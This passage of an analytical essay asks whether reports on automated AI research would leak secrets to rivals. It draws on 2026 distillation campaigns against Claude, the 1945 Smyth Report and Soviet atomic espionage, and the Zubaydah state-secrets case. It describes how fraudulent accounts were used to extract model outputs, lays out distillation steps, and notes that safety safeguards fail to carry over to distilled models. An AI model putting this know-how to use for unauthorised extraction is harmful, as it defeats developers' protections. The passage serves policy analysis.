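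Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag of open-weight models on an index of general benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. R1 had been 130 days behind at its release, counting from the day o1 was announced.

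The lag looks longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry estimated a lag of six to seven months from the scores of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Epoch AI puts the average gap on its general index at four months since January 2026.

Government testers found the reverse for the previous version, GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, judged it similar to a model from December 2025 overall, but to one from February 2026 in cybersecurity. AISI, its British counterpart, estimated a cybersecurity gap of four to seven months, down from a gap of six to ten months for earlier models. The measured gap also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of roughly four to six months on public benchmarks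 but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

Some of the gap comes from differences in computing power rather than secrecy. About 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A Chinese developer that knew every American method would still need time on scarce chips to apply those methods. If that took two months, secrecy would account for only about one month of a 93-day gap. Independent research also narrows the gap without any leak.

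Knowing the method doesn't guarantee an equally good model. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that DeepSeek's R1 didn't match o1 on a set of machine-learning tasks. Eleven months after o1's release, no downloadable model had matched o1 on those tasks, although DeepSeek's method had been public for most of that time.

In another respect the ceiling is too low, because these estimates count from a closed model's public release. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Q* was an early form of o1 and already contained the central idea, OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek lasted about 14 months rather than four.

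Keeping a model from the public doesn't necessarily prolong its developer's lead. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders. GLM-5.3 followed in August, according to the timeline in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that it too was strong at building complete attacks autonomously. Few outsiders had been able to use Mythos Preview, but the announcement had made it public that such a model existed.

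All of these gaps come from released models that outsiders could test. Methods for automating AI research may never appear in a product. A competitor might notice that a developer's models were improving faster, but more chips or better data could explain that equally well. OpenAI had to show customers what o1 could do to sell it. A developer whose agents run its experiments has no such reason to reveal how well they work, so a required report could be the first believable evidence a rival sees.

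## Copying models through their outputs: the campaigns against Claude

A competitor that can't obtain a developer's methods can still use distillation, which means training its own model on the answers the developer's model gives. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), three Chinese companies distilled Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through more than 16 million exchanges. American companies and the US government spent the rest of the year trying to stop the practice, and by November they seemed to be having some success.

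### How distillation works

Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the model in training the student. The work has four steps:

1. Choose a skill and collect prompts that exercise it, such as thousands of programming problems.
2. Send the prompts to the teacher and save its answers.
3. Throw out the poor answers, such as code that fails its tests.
4. Train the student on the remaining pairs of prompts and answers.

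In the last step, the student goes through each answer one word or word-piece at a time and gives a probability to every possible next word. Training makes the teacher's actual word more likely by reducing a penalty:

penalty = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's word)

The penalty is about 2.3 if the student gave that word a probability of 0.1, and about 0.1 if it gave a probability of 0.9. After training on millions of words, the student writes much as the teacher would, even in reply to similar prompts that were not in the collection.

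A teacher can also set problems or grade the student's attempts. The student learns by reinforcement learning, with the grade as the reward. This is useful for tasks such as writing a summary, where no simple program can check the answer.

Most frontier developers distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Researchers also distil other people's models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They then used these examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

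Distillation is not illegal in itself. But OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict it for anyone without permission. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

### What Anthropic reported in February

Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and divided the traffic among three companies.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it sought |
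|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against set criteria, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use, and coordinating several tools or agents |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than one per cent. DeepSeek's total was still about 30 times the number of answers that the Shanghai researchers used, so a small campaign could have been useful.

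Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence from network addresses, data attached to the requests and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their own services. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's traffic also fitted its published product plans.

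Outsiders can't check these matches without Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it used the findings to argue for export controls on chips. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reports that sceptical commentators online pointed out that Anthropic had itself been accused over its data collection, including in a case over scraping Reddit. In 2025 the company had also agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The commentators' point about consistency is fair, but it doesn't make the findings less likely to be true.

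The abilities of a publicly sold model can start to leak within a day of its release. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. By comparison, the manufacturers in Mansfield's survey usually took a year or more to learn of a rival's decision, and DeepSeek took four months to release a competitor to o1.

The clearest strategic facts to leak in this episode were about the Chinese companies. A company that wants to extract a particular ability has to ask for it many thousands of times, and its questions reveal its priorities. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so Anthropic learned which skills MiniMax was working on before MiniMax's customers did.

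### The dispute between the United States and China

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo in April accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. He promised the government would share information about the campaigns and help companies coordinate their defences. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the promised actions underwhelming.

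The reported numbers kept growing. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July and 23 million to Moonshot. It also attributed 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times DeepSeek's total in the February account. Better detection may explain some of the increase. The counts also measure traffic rather than training data. Z.ai, for example, used most of its 3.4 million exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

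On 8 September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published an advisory about Chinese companies that distil American models. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies judged that distillation had significantly shortened the companies' development times and reduced their costs. They advised American developers to detect suspicious use, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers.

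The advisory is weak on at least one point. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they didn't say so.

The next day, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. It had said in July that many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models.

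The Reuters investigation in November partly supports both accounts. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, including papers, patents and company disclosures, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Alibaba researchers had openly described using OpenAI's models to make training material, which fits the ministry's claim that the practice is normal. The spread of distillation also fits the agencies' claim about its scale.

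Sources still disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### Blocked copying and scarcer chips

By late November, Z.ai and Moonshot were having trouble with their next major models. American developers had made their models harder to distil, and since 19 November a Commerce Department rule had restricted Chinese companies' access to American chips in other countries. The rule requires a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

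Timing helps to separate the effect of the chip rule from that of safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported on 26 November that it was late, when the chip rule had been in force for only a week. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards. The same person said Z.ai had hoped to release the model by the end of the year, but the chip rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

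If the year-end target was realistic, everything other than the new rule had delayed Z.ai by two months at most, and the safeguards caused part of that delay. The longer delay, from the limits on chips, was still a forecast.

*Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the safeguards had slowed Moonshot's work enough that the company began distilling models from Google and Meta instead. Moonshot also expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, but only if it lost all access to computing power abroad. That longer interval is therefore an estimate of the possible effect of chip limits, not of blocked distillation.

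These accounts come from a few anonymous people, but the next year may provide better evidence. Moonshot rents chips abroad, while Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips. Both face similar safeguards from American developers. If Moonshot falls much further behind than Z.ai in 2027, the chip rule will probably be a large part of the reason.

The two effects also interact. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation lets a team keep the answer to an expensive query and train on it repeatedly. A company that lost access to either those answers or chips would therefore need more of the other. Moonshot's Kimi K3 seems to have depended on both. The NSA, CISA and FBI said Moonshot trained it with a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and KIberblick cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for the same model.

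### What a copied model leaves out

Distillation transfers abilities and a style of behaviour, such as how a model breaks a problem into parts, when it uses a tool and how it words a reply. But Reuters notes that the process can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation could also help a student acquire dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. Claude's safeguards against misuse did not transfer.

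Copying a model through its outputs mostly doesn't reveal how it was trained. Many different training runs could produce the same correct answer to a programming question, so a student model can learn the answer without its developer learning which run produced it. Raw reasoning is a partial exception, because it shows what a developer has taught its model to do before answering, though not how the developer taught it.

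Claude's answers reveal almost no strategic facts. They contain no reliable record of how Anthropic divides its chips, what it plans to build next or how much faster its researchers work with AI. A rival with all of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would still have to guess the figures that Chan and colleagues want governments to collect. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 cautioned more broadly that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

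A rival can estimate one of these facts, the speed-up from automation, by using the models for its own research. Anthropic found that Alibaba had used Claude to help build reinforcement-learning environments and advance research on model architecture. It also found that SenseTime, another Chinese company, had used Claude to launch and monitor training runs. Both companies could see how much Claude helped their own researchers and guess that it helped Anthropic's at least as much.

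However, that estimate leaves out any better model that a developer keeps to itself. As of September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which the general public could use. Some attempts may have gone unnoticed, but a rival needs access to a model to distil it. Reports on automated AI research would mostly cover internally deployed models, and distillation leaks very little about those until their developers release them.

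A report that described only the abilities of a public model would therefore tell a distiller almost nothing new. But the campaigns against Claude did not show rivals how computing power is distributed or what share of code changes experts review, so distillation is not evidence that reporting those figures is harmless.

### How closing a leak changes the value of a report

Blocking distillation reduces baseline leakage, much as separating secrets inside a company would. Suppose a fact can reach a rival by three independent routes, with chances of 50, 40 and 20 per cent. The chance that the rival doesn't learn it by any of them is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24 per cent. If the developer closes the first route, that chance doubles to 48 per cent, so a report containing the fact is twice as likely to be news to the rival.

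If a route had a chance *p* of carrying a fact to a rival, closing it multiplies the chance that the fact would be news to the rival by 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). Distillation had a high *p* for a public model's abilities, so blocking it makes a detailed account of those abilities much more revealing. Blocking it barely changes whether the rival already knows how computing power is divided, because *p* was close to zero for that figure.

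Copying a model through its outputs can still change how much the figure is worth to a rival. A company that can copy its competitors' results has less need to know which research produced them. In the earlier example, a rival was 25 per cent confident that letting AI agents run its experiments would work. It stood to gain 100 if they did and lose 60 if they didn't, so a report that settled the question was worth 25 to it.

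Suppose this rival could instead wait for a competitor to try the method, then distil the better models that resulted. If that gave it 80 of the 100 without any risk, trying the method itself would add only 20, and the report would be worth 5. If the competitor then blocked distillation, the rival would have to do its own research, and the same report would be worth 25 again.

Chip limits have the opposite effect, because a rival with fewer chips can do less with what it learns. If the limits halved the rival's gain from the method to 50, the report would be worth 12.5, which is less than 25 but more than the 5 it was worth when the rival could copy freely. A government that restricts both chips and distillation could therefore make a report more or less valuable to a rival, depending on which restriction works better.

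The agencies' advice to alter answers for suspected distillers could also make an accurate formal report more valuable to rivals, because a rival that suspects its copied data is unreliable has to spend more on checking it.

An argument based on current leaks can therefore become outdated. In July 2026, a legislator could have cited Alibaba's millions of exchanges as proof that American developers had little left to hide about their public models. By late November, safeguards had reportedly slowed two of the main Chinese developers, but a law passed because of the July evidence would still require the same reports. Moonshot's move to Google and Meta models suggests that a rival can also resume copying by switching to other models.

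A reporting law could allow for this by requiring the regulator to reassess each entry every year. If publishing a figure was harmless because the information was already leaking, and that leak has since closed, the regulator could collect the figure in confidence instead.

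## The Smyth Report of 1945: an official account of a project already penetrated by spies

In August 1945, the US government published a history of its atomic bomb project. Officials did not yet know how much Soviet spies had already told Moscow about it. Historians have since seen many of the documents from both sides, so we can compare what the spies supplied with what the official account added.

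The Smyth Report is known by the name of its author, the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The War Department released it to broadcasters on the evening of 11 August, two days after the bombing of Nagasaki, and to newspapers for the next morning. In September, Princeton University Press published its own edition, which stayed on the New York Times bestseller list until January.

### Why the government published it

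Smyth wrote in his preface that citizens could decide national policy wisely only if they were informed, and that the country's scientists and engineers could explain the bomb to everyone else. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was more worried about leaks. In a comment on Wellerstein's *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012), the historian Stan Norris explains that thousands of staff were about to return to normal life, and Groves wanted to limit what they could disclose. In his foreword, Groves warned that anyone who disclosed more than the report did would face severe penalties under the Espionage Act. He also had Smyth name more people, because scientists who felt overlooked might give away secrets while claiming credit.

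Groves thought the general outline would come out in the newspapers anyway. He also expected the Soviet Union to take a long time, perhaps 20 years, to build a bomb. *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011) explains that Groves believed industrial engineering and uranium mattered much more than pure science.

Smyth and Richard Tolman, one of Groves's scientific advisers, wrote the rules for what could go in. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, prints them in full. They amount to three tests:

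1. The information was important for understanding the project as a whole, or was of real scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
2. Competent scientists generally knew it already, or could guess it from public knowledge and the fact that the project had succeeded.
3. It had no real bearing on making bombs, or a team of 15, at most five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

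Quist says information had to pass all three tests, but the rules he prints join the second and third with "or". On that looser reading, Smyth could publish a fact that helped with making bombs if other scientists could guess it. On either reading, he could not publish information about the actual construction of a bomb.

The second test is an early version of the argument that a report exposes little if rivals already know its contents. But the people who wrote the test didn't know what the spies had sent, so they based it on what scientists in general could work out. They also applied it to each fact separately. A foreign physicist might have guessed each of several ways to make bomb fuel without knowing which ones the Americans had made work on an industrial scale.

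Three months later, a committee under Tolman wrote a broader policy for releasing atomic information. It accepted that a fact already substantially known outside the project could be considered for release, but it rejected "information that cannot be kept secret" as a reason, so an expected leak was not enough. The committee also advised against circulating its full guide to what was secret, because the list would give readers an overall picture of the project. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over from Groves, told its staff that for certain topics, foreign publication did not by itself authorise release at home. The US Supreme Court later considered a similar distinction between public knowledge and official confirmation in United States v. Zubaydah.

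The censors cut a great deal. Wellerstein finds that they left little more than basic nuclear physics from the work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. The published chapter on Los Alamos hardly goes past April 1943. The report has only two paragraphs on the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, which took a fifth of the project's resources.

### What the spies had supplied

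In October 1941, Soviet intelligence learned that an atomic bomb was feasible when John Cairncross, a Briton spying for the Soviets, passed on a secret British report. It concluded that about 25 pounds of enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped discussing nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin about it.

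The most valuable technical material came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, and Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there. They revealed that a plutonium bomb would fizzle if it used the simple gun design, which fires one piece of fuel into another, because plutonium releases stray neutrons that start the reaction too early. The Americans had instead used implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core from all sides. In mid-October 1945, the head of Soviet state security sent a report based on Fuchs's information that gave the plutonium bomb's design, dimensions and components, according to Kramer's *Documenting the Early Soviet Nuclear Weapons Program*.

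| Kind of information | What spies supplied | What the Smyth Report published |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb design | Detailed description of the implosion bomb | Nothing on implosion, and a vague statement about the gun design |
| Production methods | Techniques for enriching uranium, plant designs and data on plutonium | Which methods had worked and roughly how, with most of the chemistry and metallurgy removed |
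| General plan | Evidence that a bomb was feasible, and scattered news of the project's progress | One organised account of the project's scale, methods and main problems |

The Smyth Report and the spies' material overlapped least on design, where the spies provided far more information. The report was strongest on the project's general plan, which a reader of the stolen papers would have had to piece together.

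For years, however, the Soviet leadership did little with the stolen material. Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's secret police chief, suspected a Western trick to make Moscow waste resources. "If this is disinformation, I'll put you all in the cellar," he told an intelligence adviser, according to a former KGB officer's account in The Independent. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), the historian gives a second reason: the German army was advancing on Moscow in late 1941, and a bomb that would take years to build could not help.

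Stalin ordered a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima and eight days after the Smyth Report appeared in newspapers. Holloway attributes the decision to Hiroshima. By the time anyone in Moscow read the report, two explosions had confirmed its most important strategic fact, that atomic bombs worked. Stalin used the same order to direct Soviet intelligence to collect more on the American project, so he did not regard the published account as a substitute for spying.

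### How the report spread inside the Soviet programme

Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the Soviet project, received the report immediately. In a companion article to Zubok's *Atomic Espionage and Its Soviet “Witnesses”*, the Russian physicist Yuri Smirnov writes that a translation was ready for publication by 10 November 1945. A railway publishing house printed about 30,000 copies the following January.

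A large print run mattered because Soviet secrecy kept the spies' material from most of the people who could have used it. According to Schweber and colleagues, only Beria and Kurchatov could see all of it. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Kurchatov gained a reputation for scientific intuition, though his insights often came from stolen papers. He couldn't tell his staff where an answer came from, so they had to work it out again. Many of them believed another Soviet group had been studying the same problem.

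By 1951 the Soviet programme involved more than 600,000 people. Most were mining uranium, searching for it or building plants, but about 100,000 worked in the laboratories and factories. Any of them could read the Smyth Report because it was a published book. The historian Michael Gordin, whose account of the period Schweber and colleagues review, describes engineers new to the field using the report as a textbook and as a list of problems to solve.

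The table compares only contents, so it misses this benefit. Even if Kurchatov had already had every fact in the Smyth Report in his safe, he could not have handed those files to thousands of engineers. Whether a rival "already knows" something therefore depends on who in its organisation knows it, and whether they can tell the people doing the work.

### Checking the spies against the report

An official account can also make stolen secrets more valuable by helping a reader decide whether stolen papers are genuine. Suppose a paper has an even chance of being genuine. A genuine one would agree with the published report on any given point 95 per cent of the time, and a crude fake half the time. If the paper agrees on five independent points, the chance that it is genuine rises from 50 to 96 per cent. The reader can then trust the rest of the paper more, including details that censors removed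 from the report.

But this works badly if the same government might have written both documents, because a careful fake would match the report. Some Soviet intelligence officers seem to have distrusted the report itself. Alexander Feklisov, who handled Fuchs in London, claimed in his memoirs that it contained disinformation aimed at foreign scientists. Zubok rejects the claim, and a false account would have been hard to sustain when thousands of American scientists knew the work. His claim still suggests that official confirmation does not convince every reader.

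Ethan Pollock, one of the historians writing with Schweber, argues that the stolen data became valuable only after experts combined it with open sources. The historians don't identify any stolen paper that Kurchatov accepted because the Smyth Report agreed with it, so it is a reasonable inference, not an established fact, that the report helped check the spies' information. It is better documented that scientists checked the information by repeating the work. Schweber and Wellerstein write that German scientists brought to the Soviet Union formed the core of a separate effort to test it. Holloway gives the Germans a smaller role. He says about 200 of them worked on uranium enrichment and some other tasks, while Soviet scientists repeated much of the bomb work without knowing why.

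### The sentence about reactor poisoning

One sentence shows how closely Soviet readers may have studied the text. Some fission products absorb neutrons and can stop a reactor's chain reaction, an effect called poisoning. The August edition disclosed that unforeseen poisoning had nearly prevented the Hanford reactors from operating. Groves had considered this a borderline secret, and the Princeton edition left the sentence out.

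The Russian translators named the Princeton edition as their main source, yet their version includes, word for word, the sentence missing from that edition. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who compared the texts in 1948, concluded that a Soviet expert had screened the report closely. Many later writers go further, arguing that the deletion drew attention to the problem.

A simpler possibility is that a translator in a hurry started from the August text, added the Princeton edition's changes and didn't notice that a sentence had been removed. Either way, removing the sentence from one edition didn't take back a fact that the government had already published, and the British edition of 1945 and an American government reprint of 1947 both kept it. Soviet engineers could learn from the sentence to expect trouble, but not which substance caused it or how the Americans had overcome it.

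### How much time did the report save?

The physicist Leo Szilard, who had worked on the American project, complained that the report "clearly indicates the road" other countries would need to follow to build a bomb. Gordin thinks critics like Szilard were more right than Groves in the circumstances of the late 1940s. Wellerstein stresses in his 2012 article that the censors removed more than they left in. These judgements are compatible, because Szilard worried about the general direction, while Groves had the censors concentrate on technical details.

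Holloway attributes the Soviet success more to strong Soviet physicists, the spies and the search for uranium than to the Smyth Report. He thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without intelligence, but more slowly. He also notes that it pursued every production route at once, as the Americans had. That makes the report less valuable as a guide to which routes worked, though it could still have helped engineers on each of them.

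Barton Bernstein, a historian in the same symposium as Schweber, considers it unclear how much the report sped up the Soviet bomb. Kurchatov thought that 100 tons of uranium oxide found in Germany had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, but no historian has a similar estimate for the report. The stolen designs had a clearer effect, since the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, copied the American plutonium bomb. Even so, Yulii Khariton, who led the Soviet weapons laboratory, said the stolen material still required an enormous amount of work before his physicists could use it.

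### Did publication protect the remaining secrets?

Groves wanted the report to limit what his former staff would disclose, and in one well-documented case it did. In November 1945, Beria sent agents to Copenhagen with 22 questions, prepared by Kurchatov and other scientists, for the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had advised the Manhattan Project. Bohr answered them and gave the agents a copy of the Smyth Report. Smirnov compared his answers with the report and found that they barely went beyond it.

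Smyth wrote that a splitting uranium atom releases between one and three neutrons on average. Bohr was more exact, saying it releases more than two. The United States kept its precise figure, 2.5, secret until 1950, but physicists had published an estimate of 2.3 before the war. The report's broad range therefore protected very little.

The line also held for physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who had not worked on the bomb. They worked out the physics behind the report and submitted a book about it in 1946. Officials delayed the book until 1948 and persuaded them to drop their discussion of implosion, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly. In a later book, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, Wellerstein observes that "disclosure could be a form of control as well." But a published line could only restrain people who wanted to obey it, and Fuchs kept passing secrets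 until 1948.

The Smyth Report helped democratic debate, but in a lopsided way. Censors passed the physics, including how fission worked, but cut most of the chemistry and metallurgy, so readers came away thinking that physicists had built the bomb almost alone. The government also kept the size of its nuclear arsenal from the public and, for years, from Congress, where senators complained that they couldn't set a sensible military budget without knowing it.

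### How far the comparison with AI reports holds

Proposed reports on automated AI research, by contrast, would mostly give officials current figures and leave out the science. The Smyth Report is therefore weak evidence about the harm from disclosing figures such as how a developer divides its computing power this quarter. It is better evidence about the harm from disclosing general accounts of which methods have worked.

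The Smyth Report was also public, which accounted for much of its value to the Soviet programme. If a spy stole a confidential AI filing, the recipients would probably guard it as closely as Kurchatov guarded Fuchs's papers, and most of their engineers would never see it. A developer's legal duty to be truthful makes the original filing credible, but the recipients couldn't be sure that a stolen copy matched it. A public report avoids both problems. It could also give managers at a company that already held stolen files a lawful source to cite when they told their staff what to build.

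Reports on AI research could, however, add more risk than Smyth's did because of their timing. Smyth described finished work after two bombs had shown the world that it succeeded, so nobody needed his report to know that a bomb was possible. An AI developer would report on work in progress, perhaps before any product had shown that a method worked. A closer comparison would be a report on the Manhattan Project filed in 1943, when Beria still doubted his spies. If he had obtained and believed it, the Soviet programme might have expanded sooner, though a country fighting for survival could have spared little for it.

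A rival AI developer could act much faster than the Soviet Union, which had to find uranium and build an industry, and took four years after Hiroshima to test a bomb. DeepSeek released its reasoning model about four months after OpenAI announced o1. A company that already has chips, data and trained staff may only need to learn which approach to try, and the Smyth Report's rules treated that kind of information as the safest to release.

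## United States v. Zubaydah: confirming what is already widely known

The rules for the Smyth Report let officials publish some facts because other scientists could probably guess them. In March 2022, the US Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Zubaydah* that the government could refuse to confirm a fact that journalists, a former president and a foreign court had already made public. The justices disagreed sharply, and their opinions are the fullest legal argument over whether officially confirming an open secret does harm.

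### The site in Poland

Pakistani forces working with the CIA captured Zayn al-Abidin Muhammad Husayn, known as Abu Zubaydah, in March 2002. American officials wrongly believed he was a senior member of al-Qaeda. The CIA held him at secret prisons abroad, called black sites, and tortured him. He has been in the military prison at Guantánamo Bay since 2006.

Few people doubted that one of the black sites was in Poland. *In Abu Zubaydah Case, Justice Gorsuch Lays Bare the US Government's Shameful and Enduring Torture Problem* (Worthington, 2022) reproduces a summary of the evidence. Aleksander Kwaśniewski, Poland's president from 1995 to 2005, told reporters in 2012 that he had known about the site. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights found beyond reasonable doubt that the CIA had held Zubaydah in Poland from December 2002 to September 2003. The court's account of the evidence, which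 included flight records and eyewitness testimony, ran to more than 100 pages.

Polish prosecutors investigating the site asked the United States for help, and it refused. They then invited Zubaydah to send them evidence. He asked an American court to order testimony and documents from James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, two former CIA contractors who had designed the interrogation programme and used it on him.

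The government objected under the *state secrets privilege*, which lets it keep evidence out of a lawsuit if disclosure would endanger national security. A trial court dismissed the request. An appeals court partly reversed that decision, reasoning that to be a state secret, "a fact must first be a secret" (quoted in Goitein, *The State Secrets Sidestep*). The appeals court still protected the names of Polish officials and details of how the site operated.

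### Why the majority thought confirmation would do harm

Justice Stephen Breyer wrote the Supreme Court's main opinion, which began with the procedure from *United States v. Reynolds*, a 1953 case about a military plane crash. The head of the responsible department must formally claim the state secrets privilege, which Mike Pompeo had done in this case as director of the CIA. A court must then decide whether the claim is justified. The more the other side needs the evidence, the more closely the court examines the claim, but no amount of need overrides a valid claim.

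Breyer then argued that the privilege can cover a fact that is already public. A journalist or a foreign court might be wrong, but confirmation by the government "leaves virtually no doubt", in words quoted by the National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report*. Some doubt remained as long as the CIA neither confirmed nor denied the site.

Mitchell and Jessen no longer worked for the CIA, and the appeals court had concluded that private individuals couldn't confirm anything on the agency's behalf. Breyer disagreed because the two men had worked directly for the CIA and played a central part in the events. He considered confirmation from them equivalent to confirmation from the CIA itself.

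The other harm was to trust. Foreign intelligence services help the CIA on the understanding that it will keep their help secret. If the CIA confirmed a site in "Country A", Breyer wrote, services in "Countries A, B, C, D, etc." might cooperate less, according to the ABA Journal's *Sotomayor and Gorsuch dissent in SCOTUS decision blocking information*. This harm could occur even if everyone already knew about Poland, because other services would still see the CIA break a promise.

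The wording of Zubaydah's requests was decisive for the majority. Twelve of his thirteen document requests contained the word "Poland" or "Polish", so almost any answer would have confirmed or denied that the site was there. Breyer also thought Zubaydah's need was modest because so much was already public. Public knowledge therefore weakened Zubaydah's case for getting the evidence but not the government's case for withholding it.

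Five justices accepted the reasoning about confirmation. One of them, Elena Kagan, would still have let the case continue, because the lower court could separate where the CIA held Zubaydah from what it did to him there. Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito voted to dismiss the case because they thought Zubaydah hadn't shown that he needed the evidence, as Howe explains in *Fractured majority allows government to withhold information on torture*.

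### Gorsuch's dissent

Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, thought there was no secret left to protect. He saw no evidence that making the government acknowledge "what the world already knows to be true" would cause further danger (quoted in Truthout's *Supreme Court Says Torture at CIA Black Site Is a State Secret*). He thought the government wanted to obstruct the Polish investigation and avoid or delay embarrassment.

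Gorsuch also wanted judges to test such claims, if necessary by reading the evidence in private. He pointed out that officials classify far too much, and that they had classified a memo from one senior officer to another about excessive classification.

Goitein, who directs a national security programme at the Brennan Center for Justice, agrees with him. She argues that a finding by the European Court is not speculation, and that people other than American officials can establish what the American government did. She also thinks the CIA had no Polish confidences left to betray, because Poland's former president had acknowledged the site and its current prosecutors wanted the testimony. She makes an exception only for the legal risk to Polish officials who took part, and she doubts that hiding participation in war crimes serves national security.

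The critics have the better argument about doubt, because after the European Court's judgment an American admission would have changed few people's beliefs about where the site was. Official statements can also be wrong. The Jerusalem Post's *New records reveal extent of CIA detainee waterboarding after September 11* describes newly declassified records indicating that the CIA waterboarded more detainees than it had claimed.

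The argument about trust is harder to dismiss. A foreign intelligence chief deciding whether to help the CIA may care more about whether the agency keeps its word after a change of government than about what the public knows. Gorsuch replied that the government had not shown that this case would damage the CIA's relationship with any foreign intelligence service.

### The Fitzgibbon test

A similar dispute arises under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request records from federal agencies. The act exempts some records, including classified ones, but an agency can lose an exemption for information it has already officially acknowledged. *Fitzgibbon v. Central Intelligence Agency* (Sentelle, 1990) explains how to tell when this has happened. The decision came from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that decides many of these cases.

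The historian Alan Fitzgibbon was studying the 1956 disappearance in New York of Jesús de Galíndez, a critic of the Dominican dictatorship. A congressional committee had reported that the CIA had a presence in the Dominican Republic in 1960 and 1961. The trial judge ordered the agency to release documents that would confirm a presence in 1956, reasoning that acknowledging four more years would cause no greater embarrassment.

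Sentelle reversed the order. For earlier information to defeat a claim of secrecy, it must meet three conditions:

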